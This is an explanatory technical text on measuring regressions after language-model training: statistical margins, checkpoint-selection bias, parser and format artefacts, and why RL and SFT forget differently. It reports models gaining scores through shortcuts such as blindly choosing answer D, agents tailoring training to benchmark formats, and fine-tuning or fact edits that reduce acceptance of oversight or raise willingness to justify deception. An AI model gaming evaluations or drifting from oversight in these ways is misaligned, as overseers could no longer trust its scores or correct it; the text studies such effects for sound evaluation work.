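Showing that a whole suite has not regressed is much harder than showing it for one benchmark. To claim that no benchmark lost more than its margin, all 20 have to pass. The tests need no correction for false alarms, because the claim fails if any one of them fails. But if each test has 80% power, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time, even when nothing was lost. An 80% chance of passing them all requires 98.9% power on each, which takes 2.5 times as many items. With a standard error of 1 point on each benchmark, the team would have to accept a margin of about 4 points on every one. The suite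 average has a standard error of 0.22 points, so a margin of 0.6 points would be realistic for it.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) used a judge model to rate answers on a seven-point scale. Before the run, Kaplan set a bound of 0.3 points as the smallest difference of practical interest. Over 220 prompts, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B stayed within that bound, but a 3-bit version exceeded it. The 3-bit version's losses varied by task, at 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

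The study also included strict speculative decoding as a control. In this method, a small model drafts tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them by a rule that leaves the output probabilities the same as the original model's. Any measured loss would therefore point to a fault in the experiment. During development, this check exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

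### An instrument for changes in disposition

Kaplan adapted this design to behaviour in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Disposition here means a model's stable tendencies, such as accepting human oversight or passing up chances to gain resources. The instrument tests each of those two tendencies with 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, and tests refusals with 35 harmful requests. Another model classifies the replies, and the score is the share classified as aligned.

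In the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance.

The positive controls were models that Kaplan had deliberately damaged. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The model trained on only harmful answers had an aligned share of 84.5% on self-interest, compared with 96.6% for a model trained on only correct answers, a difference of 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17).

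In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, two clearly changed but the combined score did not, so checking only the combined score would have missed both changes. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two tendencies because selecting them for their large effects had probably made the effects look larger than they were. Self-interest fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run and by 12 on the new questions.

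The paper also reports the smallest change that each comparison could detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering and 6.5 or more when it did not. For harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so a result of "no change" there is weak evidence that nothing changed.

When a comparison found no change, Kaplan reported the largest change the data could not rule out. With 75% harmful training data and reasoning switched on, the model stayed within 3 points of the one trained on correct advice. That bound does not account for differences between servers, which moved the unmodified model's score by up to about 3 points. Kaplan had planned around a 5-point threshold but did not fix it before measuring, whereas the earlier study had fixed its 0.3-point bound in advance. Readers therefore need their own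 margin to judge whether the 3-point bound is tight enough.

A tight bound also applies only to the setting the testers measured. With reasoning switched off, the same 75% model was aligned on self-interest 30 points less often.

### Choosing the best of ten checkpoints

All of these tests assume that the team did not pick the checkpoint because of its scores on the same items, but teams often do. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. The average excess is about 0.6 standard deviations for two checkpoints and 2.5 for 100.

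The relevant standard deviation covers only the errors that the checkpoints do not share, because an easy set of items raises all their scores and favours none of them. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) studied software that searches automatically for the best machine-learning model. After 80 candidates, choosing on the test items inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, compared with the 1.30 allowed for by a bound based on the error of a single score. In the mathematics example, the paired standard error of 0.97 implies an unshared error of about 0.7 points per checkpoint, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look about 1.1 points better than it is.

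Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the bias across 75 training runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. They split the test items in half and chose the checkpoint with the best score on one half. That checkpoint beat the run's last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by 0.05 points on the other half. In 60 mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy on about 300 separate problems also gave no clear advantage over keeping the last checkpoint.

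Selecting a checkpoint by its scores can also distort the measured tradeoff between skills. If a team picks the checkpoint with the highest mathematics score, the mathematics gain is inflated, while scores on unrelated benchmarks with independent errors stay unbiased. If it picks by the average of 20 benchmarks with independent errors of 1 point, the best of ten checkpoints will score about 0.34 points too high on each benchmark, and every regression will look that much smaller.

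Leaderboards have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified ranks 173 entries on 500 tasks, and Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that its top score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. They estimate the inflation by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the entries again. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check the method on 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues ranked entries on half the tasks and rescored the winners on the other half. The correction reduced the typical error in the winning score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

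Reporting the score on held-out items removes the bias but adds noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly generate new candidates and keep the best. Scoring the start and end points on 64 held-out items removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. Reliably measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred held-out items.

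### Searching for changes that no benchmark names

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for changes without deciding beforehand what to measure. The method groups prompts by topic, and the old and new models answer the same prompts. For each group, another language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

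A language model will readily describe a difference that isn't there, so the team tests each hypothesis on prompts that weren't used to form it. A judge model receives the hypothesis and one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote the answer, and rates how well it fits the description of each model. The hypothesis passes if the ratings separate the two models better than chance. Because the team tests many hypotheses, it applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate.

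To test whether the method finds known changes, the team compared a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instruction. In all four runs for each persona, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated group of prompts identified the persona. This is a fairly easy test, since an explicit instruction tends to change behaviour strongly.

They then applied it to models altered by other researchers' methods. The table shows how many of the tested hypotheses passed on average.

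| Change to the model | Persona statements | Openings of encyclopedia-style texts | Questions that invite misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning examples | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 15 |

After edits to ten facts, the model often strayed into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR, although the edits should have had a narrow effect. One of them had involved Albania's capital. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional yes-or-no version of the persona test had shown almost no change.

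The Harry Potter result is reassuring about false alarms, since none of 135 hypotheses passed on the persona statements. But the result depended heavily on the prompts. On encyclopedia-style openings, the altered model left blanks or made factual errors slightly more often.

A description that passes the test helps to tell the two models apart, but parts of it may still be false. Many hypotheses combine several differences, and the system doesn't separately test the short summaries it writes from them, including the one about Albania and the USSR. The method can also miss rare failures, because it compares typical answers. At about nine cents per hypothesis, it is cheap enough to run before a release, and a team can then write a dedicated benchmark, with its own margin, for any change that worries them.

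## Changes in answer format that look like changes in skill

If training changes how a model writes its answers, its score can rise or fall while its skill stays the same. Statistical tests use each item's mark regardless of the reason for it, so adding items or training runs will only confirm that the score changed.

### From a written answer to a mark

A model generates text until it ends its response or reaches a length limit. The marking program's parser then searches that text for an answer in the format specified in the prompt. If the parser finds none, a fallback rule may try looser patterns.

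*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, has a strict parser that accepts only a letter inside answer tags. The developers added a lenient parser with fallback rules after seeing how models responded.

The length limit alone can determine the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's 1,319 problems under different limits, using the same prompts and parser each time.

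| Limit (tokens) | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Training that shortens answers can produce a false gain if the token limit cuts off the original model's longer answers. In their study of reasoning in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the original Qwen model scored 20.8 with a limit of 1,536 tokens, because it did not reach a final answer on 670 of 1,000 items. With 4,096 tokens it scored 77.2. The fine-tuned versions typically reasoned in about 150 words, so the lower limit would have affected them much less. A team that tested all the models at the lower limit could have reported a large gain, although even the best fine-tuned version scored slightly below the original's 77.2.

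The choice of parser also affects the score. Verma ran three parsers on the same saved answers. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, requiring a number after the marker "####" gave 87.9%, and a rule based on phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

A parser may misread one checkpoint's answers more often than the other's, so using the same parser for both doesn't remove the problem. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on speeding up models by skipping layers, compares a modified checkpoint with its base model on GSM8K. The modified checkpoint scores 5.3 points higher under a strict rule and 5.5 points lower under a last-number rule. The strict rule failed to extract about a fifth of the base model's answers. The modified checkpoint often ended its answers with a line such as "Confidence: 95%", and the last-number rule took 95 as the answer. Using the strict rule first, and the last-number rule only when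 the strict rule fails, avoids most errors of both kinds.

### The commonsense loss in the Greek study

Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked models for a final line stating the answer. Their first scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response, so when a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took an option from the explanation instead. On one test, this error gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points. The corrected scorer reads the requested line first and searches the rest of the response only if that line is missing.

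Even with careful scoring, all 12 fine-tuned models showed a commonsense deficit of 3.0 points, which the team first attributed to forgetting. When they retested the models on the same 300 items with a prompt that asked for only a letter, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the models never lost the ability. Their result supports this but doesn't establish it. With 300 items, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the small gain means only that the second test found no loss. The letter-only prompt also leaves out the long reasoning the models were trained to produce. The models may still do worse when they reason first, which is how people would use them.

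A second answer format also has to suit the task. On logic items with three possible answers, the letter-only prompt reduced the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

Format failures were most common in the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which left out the requested line in 70% of its answers. The team retrained it on the same data plus a small number of examples (2%) that skipped the reasoning and ended with the correct line, and the failure rate fell to 26%.

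| gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format failures, original model | 2.4% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Format failures, before repair | 34.9% | 83.5% | 77.4% |
| Format failures, after repair | 17.2% | 25.7% | 50.9% |
| Score on all items, original model | 90.7 | 63.2 | 32.2 |
| Score on all items, before repair | 74.6 | 53.7 | 25.2 |
| Score on all items, after repair | 78.6 | 53.3 | 26.5 |
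| Score on answers in the requested format, before repair | 92.2 | 60.2 | 36.5 |
| Score on answers in the requested format, after repair | 94.4 | 58.2 | 30.0 |

In mathematics, the fine-tuned model's answers in the requested format scored at least as well as the original model's answers did overall. But the formatted answers may come from easier problems, because a model is probably more likely to finish in the requested format when its solution has gone well. Before the repair, the scorer marked only about 42% of the other mathematics answers as correct. Either the scorer missed correct answers or the model did worse on those problems, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

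Format explains less of the commonsense loss. The repair removed most of the format failures, but the score stayed about the same. The score should have risen if many correct answers had been marked wrong for lacking a final line. The fallback search was already marking about half of the unformatted answers as correct, so it was probably finding most of the correct ones. Much of the remaining 10-point gap must have another cause, perhaps a real loss of skill or an unlucky training run.

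The repair, which used a small amount of formatted data, also recovered 4.1 of the 7.3 points that gpt-oss had lost on a set of Greek tests. But those tests are scored from the probabilities of the answer options, so a parser that failed to find a final answer line couldn't have caused the loss.

For Qwen, counting only answers in the requested format from both the original and the fine-tuned model reduces the mathematics loss from 9.6 points to 0.2. The commonsense loss falls from 6.6 to 4.0, and the logic loss from 5.3 to 3.2.

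Dropping unreadable answers is safer when there are few of them. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), the number of readable answers varied only between 695 and 697, and the best score was 79.8% whether unreadable answers were counted as wrong or dropped.

### Gains without the skill

RL can improve formatting and accuracy together, which makes the increase in accuracy hard to interpret. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the fine-tuned Qwen model further, rewarding it for answering correctly, writing the requested final line and finishing within the length limit. Format failures fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, compared with a final rate of 22.1% in a control run with random rewards. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%. They don't claim this 3.5-point increase as a gain, because it is smaller than the 7.7-point range they had seen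 between training seeds. Better formatting may also account for part of the increase.

A model can also raise its score by learning which answer option is usually correct. In *MMPostTrainBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents post-train a model that handles images, sound and video. One target was JointAVBench, a multiple-choice test of understanding audio and video together. The reference answer is D for 91.58% of its 1,948 questions, so a model that always chooses D gets a very high score without watching or hearing anything.

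Two of the trained models chose D on 65.91% and 72.64% of the items. The flagged runs that produced them scored 71.3% and 68.4%, up from 59.9% for the starting model. A high share of D answers doesn't prove that a model used the shortcut, since one that understood every clip would choose D even more often. Recall for each letter, the share of items with that correct answer that the model got right, is more informative. Macro recall, the unweighted average over the letters, was only 45.15% and 48.90% for the two models.

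Suppose a model gets 60% of items right whichever letter is correct, and training then makes it choose D blindly on a random 30% of items. Its score rises to 69.5%, but its recall on each of the other three letters falls from 60% to 42%. Its macro recall across the four letters is 49.5%, and it chooses D on about 69% of items. The two trained models come close to this pattern, so choosing D blindly could explain their entire gain. Liu and colleagues replaced the flagged scores with the starting model's score before averaging.

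A lenient scoring rule can create a similar shortcut. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on answering questions from conflicting documents, describes a system whose answers were first marked correct if they contained the right name anywhere. The labels used to train one of its components followed the same rule. Under a strict rule, the system's score fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the baselines' scores changed by a few points. Of the system's answers originally marked correct, 435 were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a simpler system.

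Other gains come from training data that matches the benchmark's format. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents written procedures for post-training a model. The agent first inspects the benchmark's evaluation code, then prepares examples that match the benchmark's prompts, output format and position of the final answer. The rules forbid training on the benchmark's own questions. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the procedures raised the average score on PostTrainBench from 23.2 to 26.9.

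Yu and colleagues used a language model to label what the agent did in each round of training, then counted how often each kind of action coincided with an improvement. Choosing data similar to the benchmark coincided with an improvement in 8 of 26 cases, changing the conversation template in 7 of 31, matching the benchmark's prompts in 8 of 46, and preference training in only 1 of 35. A round could combine several actions, so these counts don't isolate the effect of any one action.

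On GPQA, the untrained models averaged 8.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many of their answers were missing or unreadable. After training with AutoTrainess, they averaged 29.2%, but random guesses in the correct format would have produced most of that gain.

Prompting can achieve some of the same improvement without training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding solved examples to the prompt and removing the chat template raised the untrained models' average from 7.5 to 18.1. The best agent reached 23.2 by training the models. If the untrained model is tested with only a single unsuitable prompt, comparing it with the trained model therefore exaggerates what the training taught.

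### When the format is part of the skill

Failing to follow the requested format is often a real defect for users. A program that passes a model's output to another tool can't use a malformed answer, even if a person could understand it. BFCL tests this by requiring tool calls with the right syntax and exact argument values. The untrained models averaged 1.5% on it, and 1.7% with solved examples in the prompt. AutoTrainess raised the average to 96.8%, above the 85.0% of the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Much of that gain may be in formatting, which is part of what users need from tool calls.

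In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) describe a loss that users would notice. They fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on short answers about new facts in two subject areas. SmolLM3-3B's score on IFEval fell from 71% to 9% after training on biomedical questions. When asked for an all-lowercase letter to a friend about going to vote, the model wrote only one sentence, which contained a capital letter, so a more lenient parser would not recover what the user asked for.

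Across the six combinations of model and subject, scores on four benchmarks with written answers fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU, which is scored from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4. On BigBenchHard, the share of answers the parser couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. On MATH-500, the typical solution shrank from 242 words to 42 and the score fell by 28 points. Part of the mathematics loss is probably real, since a model that doesn't write out its working is likely to make more mistakes.

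It therefore makes sense to count these formatting failures as regressions but report them separately from losses of knowledge or reasoning. How much they matter depends on the use. Someone reading an explanation of a sum won't miss the "####" that a parser needs, but a business that asked for valid tool calls will notice invalid ones.

### Checks that separate the cases

A team can run most of the following checks on answers it has already saved:

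- Score the same answers with a strict and a lenient rule, and report the format-failure rate for both checkpoints. If a change disappears under the lenient rule, formatting probably caused it. The team should read some of the answers on which the rules disagree, because a lenient rule can pick up the wrong number. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing tokens, one model solved the problem and then started an unrelated one in 275 of 1,319 answers. Its score was 49% with the last-number rule and 70% with a combined rule.
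- Ask the same items in a second format, after checking that the original model can still do the task in it. A loss that appears in both formats is more likely to be a loss of skill.
- Report recall for each answer class and how often the model chooses each answer, for both the old and the new checkpoint. A gain on the most common answer with losses on the others suggests a shortcut.
- Count the answers that reach the length limit. If there are many, raise the limit until few remain and the score stops rising.

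If these checks leave the cause unclear, the team can retrain the model on the format alone. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tried this on a model that had lost accuracy in mathematics after further fine-tuning. Forcing the model to reason recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, a result the researchers had decided in advance to count as lost ability. They then trained the model on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. This recovered enough accuracy that they dropped the claim that the model had lost more than the habit of reasoning.

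## Why training for one skill changes others

Some regressions remain after a team has accounted for noise and changes in answer format, because a language model has no separate set of parameters for each skill. It uses largely the same parameters to write a proof and a cover letter, so an update that improves one also affects the other. The effect can be harmful or helpful, and researchers have proposed several ways to predict which.

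### Two gradients

Training reduces a number called the loss. In SFT, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answers. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. A training step moves the parameters against the gradient, in proportion to the step size η, also called the learning rate.

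Suppose a team trains on skill A. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the losses on skills A and B, one small step has this effect on B:

change in B's loss ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. For a model with two parameters, let g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1. The dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so B's loss rises by 0.1. The step lowers the first parameter by 0.3, which raises B's loss by 0.3, and lowers the second by 0.1, which reduces B's loss by 0.2. A's own loss falls by about 1.0.

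This conflict is called gradient interference. If g_B were (1, 2) instead, the dot product would be 5 and B's loss would fall by 0.5. This improvement, which happens even though the training data contains nothing about B, is called positive transfer.

The formula treats B's loss as a straight line, which is accurate only for small steps. The next term depends on how sharply the loss curves, and it grows with the square of the step size. If B's loss has a curvature of 10 in both directions, the step above adds ½ × 10 × (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.5. The true rise is then 0.6 instead of 0.1, and in the second example the whole gain disappears. Curvature matters most for a skill the model has already mastered. At the lowest point of B's loss the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no change, even though a step in almost any direction raises the loss.

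Real training also takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way. Common optimizers rescale each parameter's gradient, so the step doesn't point exactly opposite to g_A.

Even a correct prediction of the loss may not predict the benchmark score. If the probability of a right answer falls from 90% to 60%, the loss on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but a model that picks the most probable answer still gets the item right. On long answers, a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in the score. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and one bad token makes it wrong. If the chance of a good token falls from 99.9% to 99.5%, the loss per token rises by only 0.004, but the success rate falls from 82% to 37%.

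### Distance from the starting model

To use the gradient formula, a team needs data for skill B, and it can't have data for everything its users might ask. Another approach measures how far training has moved the model's behaviour from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, if P(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y and Q(y) is the trained model's:

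KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the starting model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer was before training than after. It is zero if nothing changed and large if the trained model rarely gives answers that used to be common. Swapping the two models gives a different number.

Here are two trained models that both answer a question correctly 96% of the time:

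| Answer | Starting model | Trained model 1 | Trained model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method X | 50% | 80% | 2% |
| Correct, method Y | 10% | 16% | 94% |
| Wrong | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| KL from the starting model | 0 | 0.64 | 2.31 |

The first model kept the starting model's preference between the two methods. The second learned to use the method the starting model had rarely chosen, as might happen in supervised fine-tuning on examples from someone who always uses that method.

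In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that the amount a model forgets depends on this distance, measured on prompts from the new task, and that RL forgets less than SFT because, among the many ways to solve a task, it tends to find one close to the starting model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved. As RL improved the new skill, scores on older tasks hardly changed. SFT reached similar new-task scores only with substantial losses elsewhere, which were worst for mathematics.

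In a much smaller experiment designed to study the cause, a simple network learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognize pictures of clothing, and was then trained further on the digits alone. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. The size of the change in its parameters explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

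Those percentages are correlations, but Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the training answers. In the digit problem, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. In another experiment, SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model matched RL's tradeoff. So the choice of training answers affects forgetting, and SFT does not have to cause more of it than RL.

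A third experiment, on the chemistry questions, tested two features of RL separately. RL is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own current answers, and it pushes the model away from wrong ones. An on-policy method that used only correct answers behaved like ordinary RL, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. This is good evidence that on-policy data caused the difference in that setup.

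The interventions don't establish that KL itself does the damage, because changing the answers changes many things besides KL. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt old skills. Their mathematical argument also leaves a gap. It proves that a form of RL ends at the nearest perfect solution, but it assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks, and it uses the KL with P and Q swapped. (The swapped version predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93%.)

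### Is on-policy data necessary?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, in experiments with four Llama and Qwen models and three target tasks. Many RL recipes penalize KL divergence from the starting model, but removing this penalty made little difference in most comparisons, so it probably doesn't explain the result. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused more forgetting than RL. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting in SFT.

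Chen and colleagues' explanation uses a toy model in which old and new behaviour are two peaks of a probability curve. SFT on the new task pulls probability towards the new peak from across the curve, including from the old peak. RL mostly moves the part of the curve that is already near the new peak. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the extreme case, in which SFT on new data alone leaves no probability on the old behaviour. The toy results depend on the setup, though. When Chen and colleagues started from a curve with a single peak, SFT lost slightly less of the old behaviour than RL, 0.64 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their toy model also has no prompts, so old and new behaviour compete directly for the same probability, whereas in a language model they usually follow different prompts.

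The main challenge came in November 2026, when Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran the earlier comparisons with more settings for SFT in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. In a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the gain by 1.03 points, equal to one item on the 97-item test, but preserved 9.27 more points on a suite of earlier skills. Chen and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also kept SFT from reaching the same target score. In one of their worst cases for SFT, training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, Joshi, Srebro and Malach found that different settings matched RL's score with essentially no loss elsewhere.

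Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy that has seen the example answer provides the target for each token. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the average change on earlier skills.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | On-policy: gain | On-policy: loss elsewhere |
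|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On-policy training was clearly better only on the bar exam questions. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which is useful to a team that can't test many. But it could also make a model forget a lot when the team chose settings by the new-task score alone.

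These results are compatible with the KL account, since a gentler SFT run may also end closer to the starting model. They count against the stronger claim that a model has to learn from its own answers to retain its skills. They also show how much a comparison of training methods can depend on tuning. On chemistry, choosing SFT's settings by the new-task score alone increased the gain on that task by 2.2 points and the loss elsewhere by 7.1 points.

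As in *InstructReplay*, most of the drops in score were on tests with written answers, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs that could be detected without testing old skills. Neither the loss on the new task nor how far the parameters had moved distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

### Where to measure the distance

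RL does not always protect old skills. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a series of recent reasoning tasks, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. Models trained with standard RL forgot earlier tasks badly. A KL penalty measured on the current task did not prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn.

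They argue that the distance has to be measured on the old tasks, and they prove a limit for that case:

fall in average reward ≤ B × √(H × KL / 2)

The limit on how far the old-task score can fall depends on the range of possible rewards, the maximum answer length in tokens, and the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, an average KL of 0.0002 guarantees that the score falls by no more than 10 points. At 0.02, the limit is 100 points, which is the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. KL measured on the new task gives no such guarantee. Luo and colleagues argue that it can stand in for the old-task value only when the old and new prompts are similar enough.

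During RL, a model can even get worse at some of its training prompts. According to *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on mathematics kept learning to solve new problems but increasingly forgot how to solve others, which limited its overall improvement.

One result conflicts with using KL as a general predictor of forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model kept more of its earlier skills than an SFT model, even though its KL from the starting model was larger. They also traced which attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) contributed to the answers. The RL model still used about 68% of the heads in the original set, and the SFT model 52%. They suggest that preserving these circuits may explain retention better than KL does.

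This is weak evidence against *RL's Razor*. It comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and RL started from the SFT model instead of the original. The team measured KL on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about KL on the new task. The link between preserved heads and preserved skills is also only a correlation.

### Larger teachers

Distillation is another test, because a larger teacher's answers may be further from what the student would write. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) taught a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student the skills of three specialist teachers. They compared SFT on the teachers' successful answers with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which each domain has its own teacher.

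The table shows the share of the teachers' gains that the student recovered, and the average change in points on benchmarks outside the training domains.

| Training domains | Teacher size | SFT: gains recovered | SFT: change elsewhere | On-policy: gains recovered | On-policy: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agent tasks | 1.7B | 98.3% | −5.4 | 96.8% | −2.1 |
| Three agent tasks | 8B | 99.3% | −14.8 | 73.3% | −3.3 |
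| Mathematics, instructions, agent task | 1.7B | 94.7% | −6.3 | 96.9% | −6.1 |
| Mathematics, instructions, agent task | 8B | 92.5% | −9.2 | 77.4% | −2.3 |

The gap between 14.8 and 3.3 points fits the KL account, but the two students had not learned equally well. The SFT student recovered nearly all of the teachers' gains, while the on-policy student recovered less than three quarters. A fair test would compare them at the same level of new skill, as Shenfeld and colleagues did. The comparison using the 1.7B teachers comes closer to this, and there the on-policy student lost 3.3 points less than the SFT student in the first setting and about the same in the second.

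The learning rate may also have contributed. Xie and colleagues tuned it separately for each method, and the rates they selected for SFT could be about five times as high as those for on-policy distillation. They also chose checkpoints by scores in the training domains, a practice that Joshi and colleagues found can greatly reduce retention. So the experiment shows that this SFT recipe with large teachers damaged other skills, but it doesn't separate the effect of on-policy data from other possible causes.

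How closely the teacher matches the student probably also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The paper attributes this to the closer match between the two Qwen models, although Gemma and Qwen differ in other ways. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives extra forgetting when the teacher is mismatched, but the derivation assumes that KL determines forgetting, so it doesn't test that idea.

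### Low-rank updates

A simpler idea is that a model forgets more when its parameters move further. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changed the parameters much more than RL did in every layer, and suggests that the larger updates overwrite what the model learned from RL. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that parameter distance predicted forgetting poorly, and Joshi and colleagues found that it gave no useful warning.

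Low-rank updates limit which changes are possible. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA, the method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used for Greek, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The update can still be large, but it can only combine 16 patterns of change, which leaves less room to disturb other skills or to learn.

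In *What Broke & Why*, Verma reports that full fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B with RL on mathematics cut its AIME score from 45.8% to 22.2% when the model reasoned before answering. The drop equals about seven of the contest's 30 problems, far more than the variation between repeated tests. By contrast, a low-rank version scored 46.7%, and a version trained by on-policy distillation scored 47.5%.

In this case, on-policy RL caused a large loss on AIME, itself a mathematics test. Verma interprets the loss as damage to the model's reasoning mode and reports that the same checkpoint can look fine when it answers without that mode. The proposed explanation is that full fine-tuning changed the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, while the low-rank update did not.

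The comparison doesn't establish this. The full run took 200 steps and the low-rank run took only 100, and the low-rank run also stored the frozen parameters in 4 bits. Verma cautions that the comparison changes more than one factor. The repeated tests also don't measure how much results vary between training seeds. A cleaner experiment would run full fine-tuning with those layers frozen, for the same number of steps and with several seeds.

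No parameter in the damaged checkpoint had moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of values in its matrix. On 2,048 tokens of mathematical text, half of the total change in log-probability fell on 5% of the tokens, mostly ones the starting model had been unsure about. A model can therefore get much worse in one setting even when its parameters have barely changed and much of the change in its predictions on familiar text is limited to a few tokens.

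### Traits that accompany the reward

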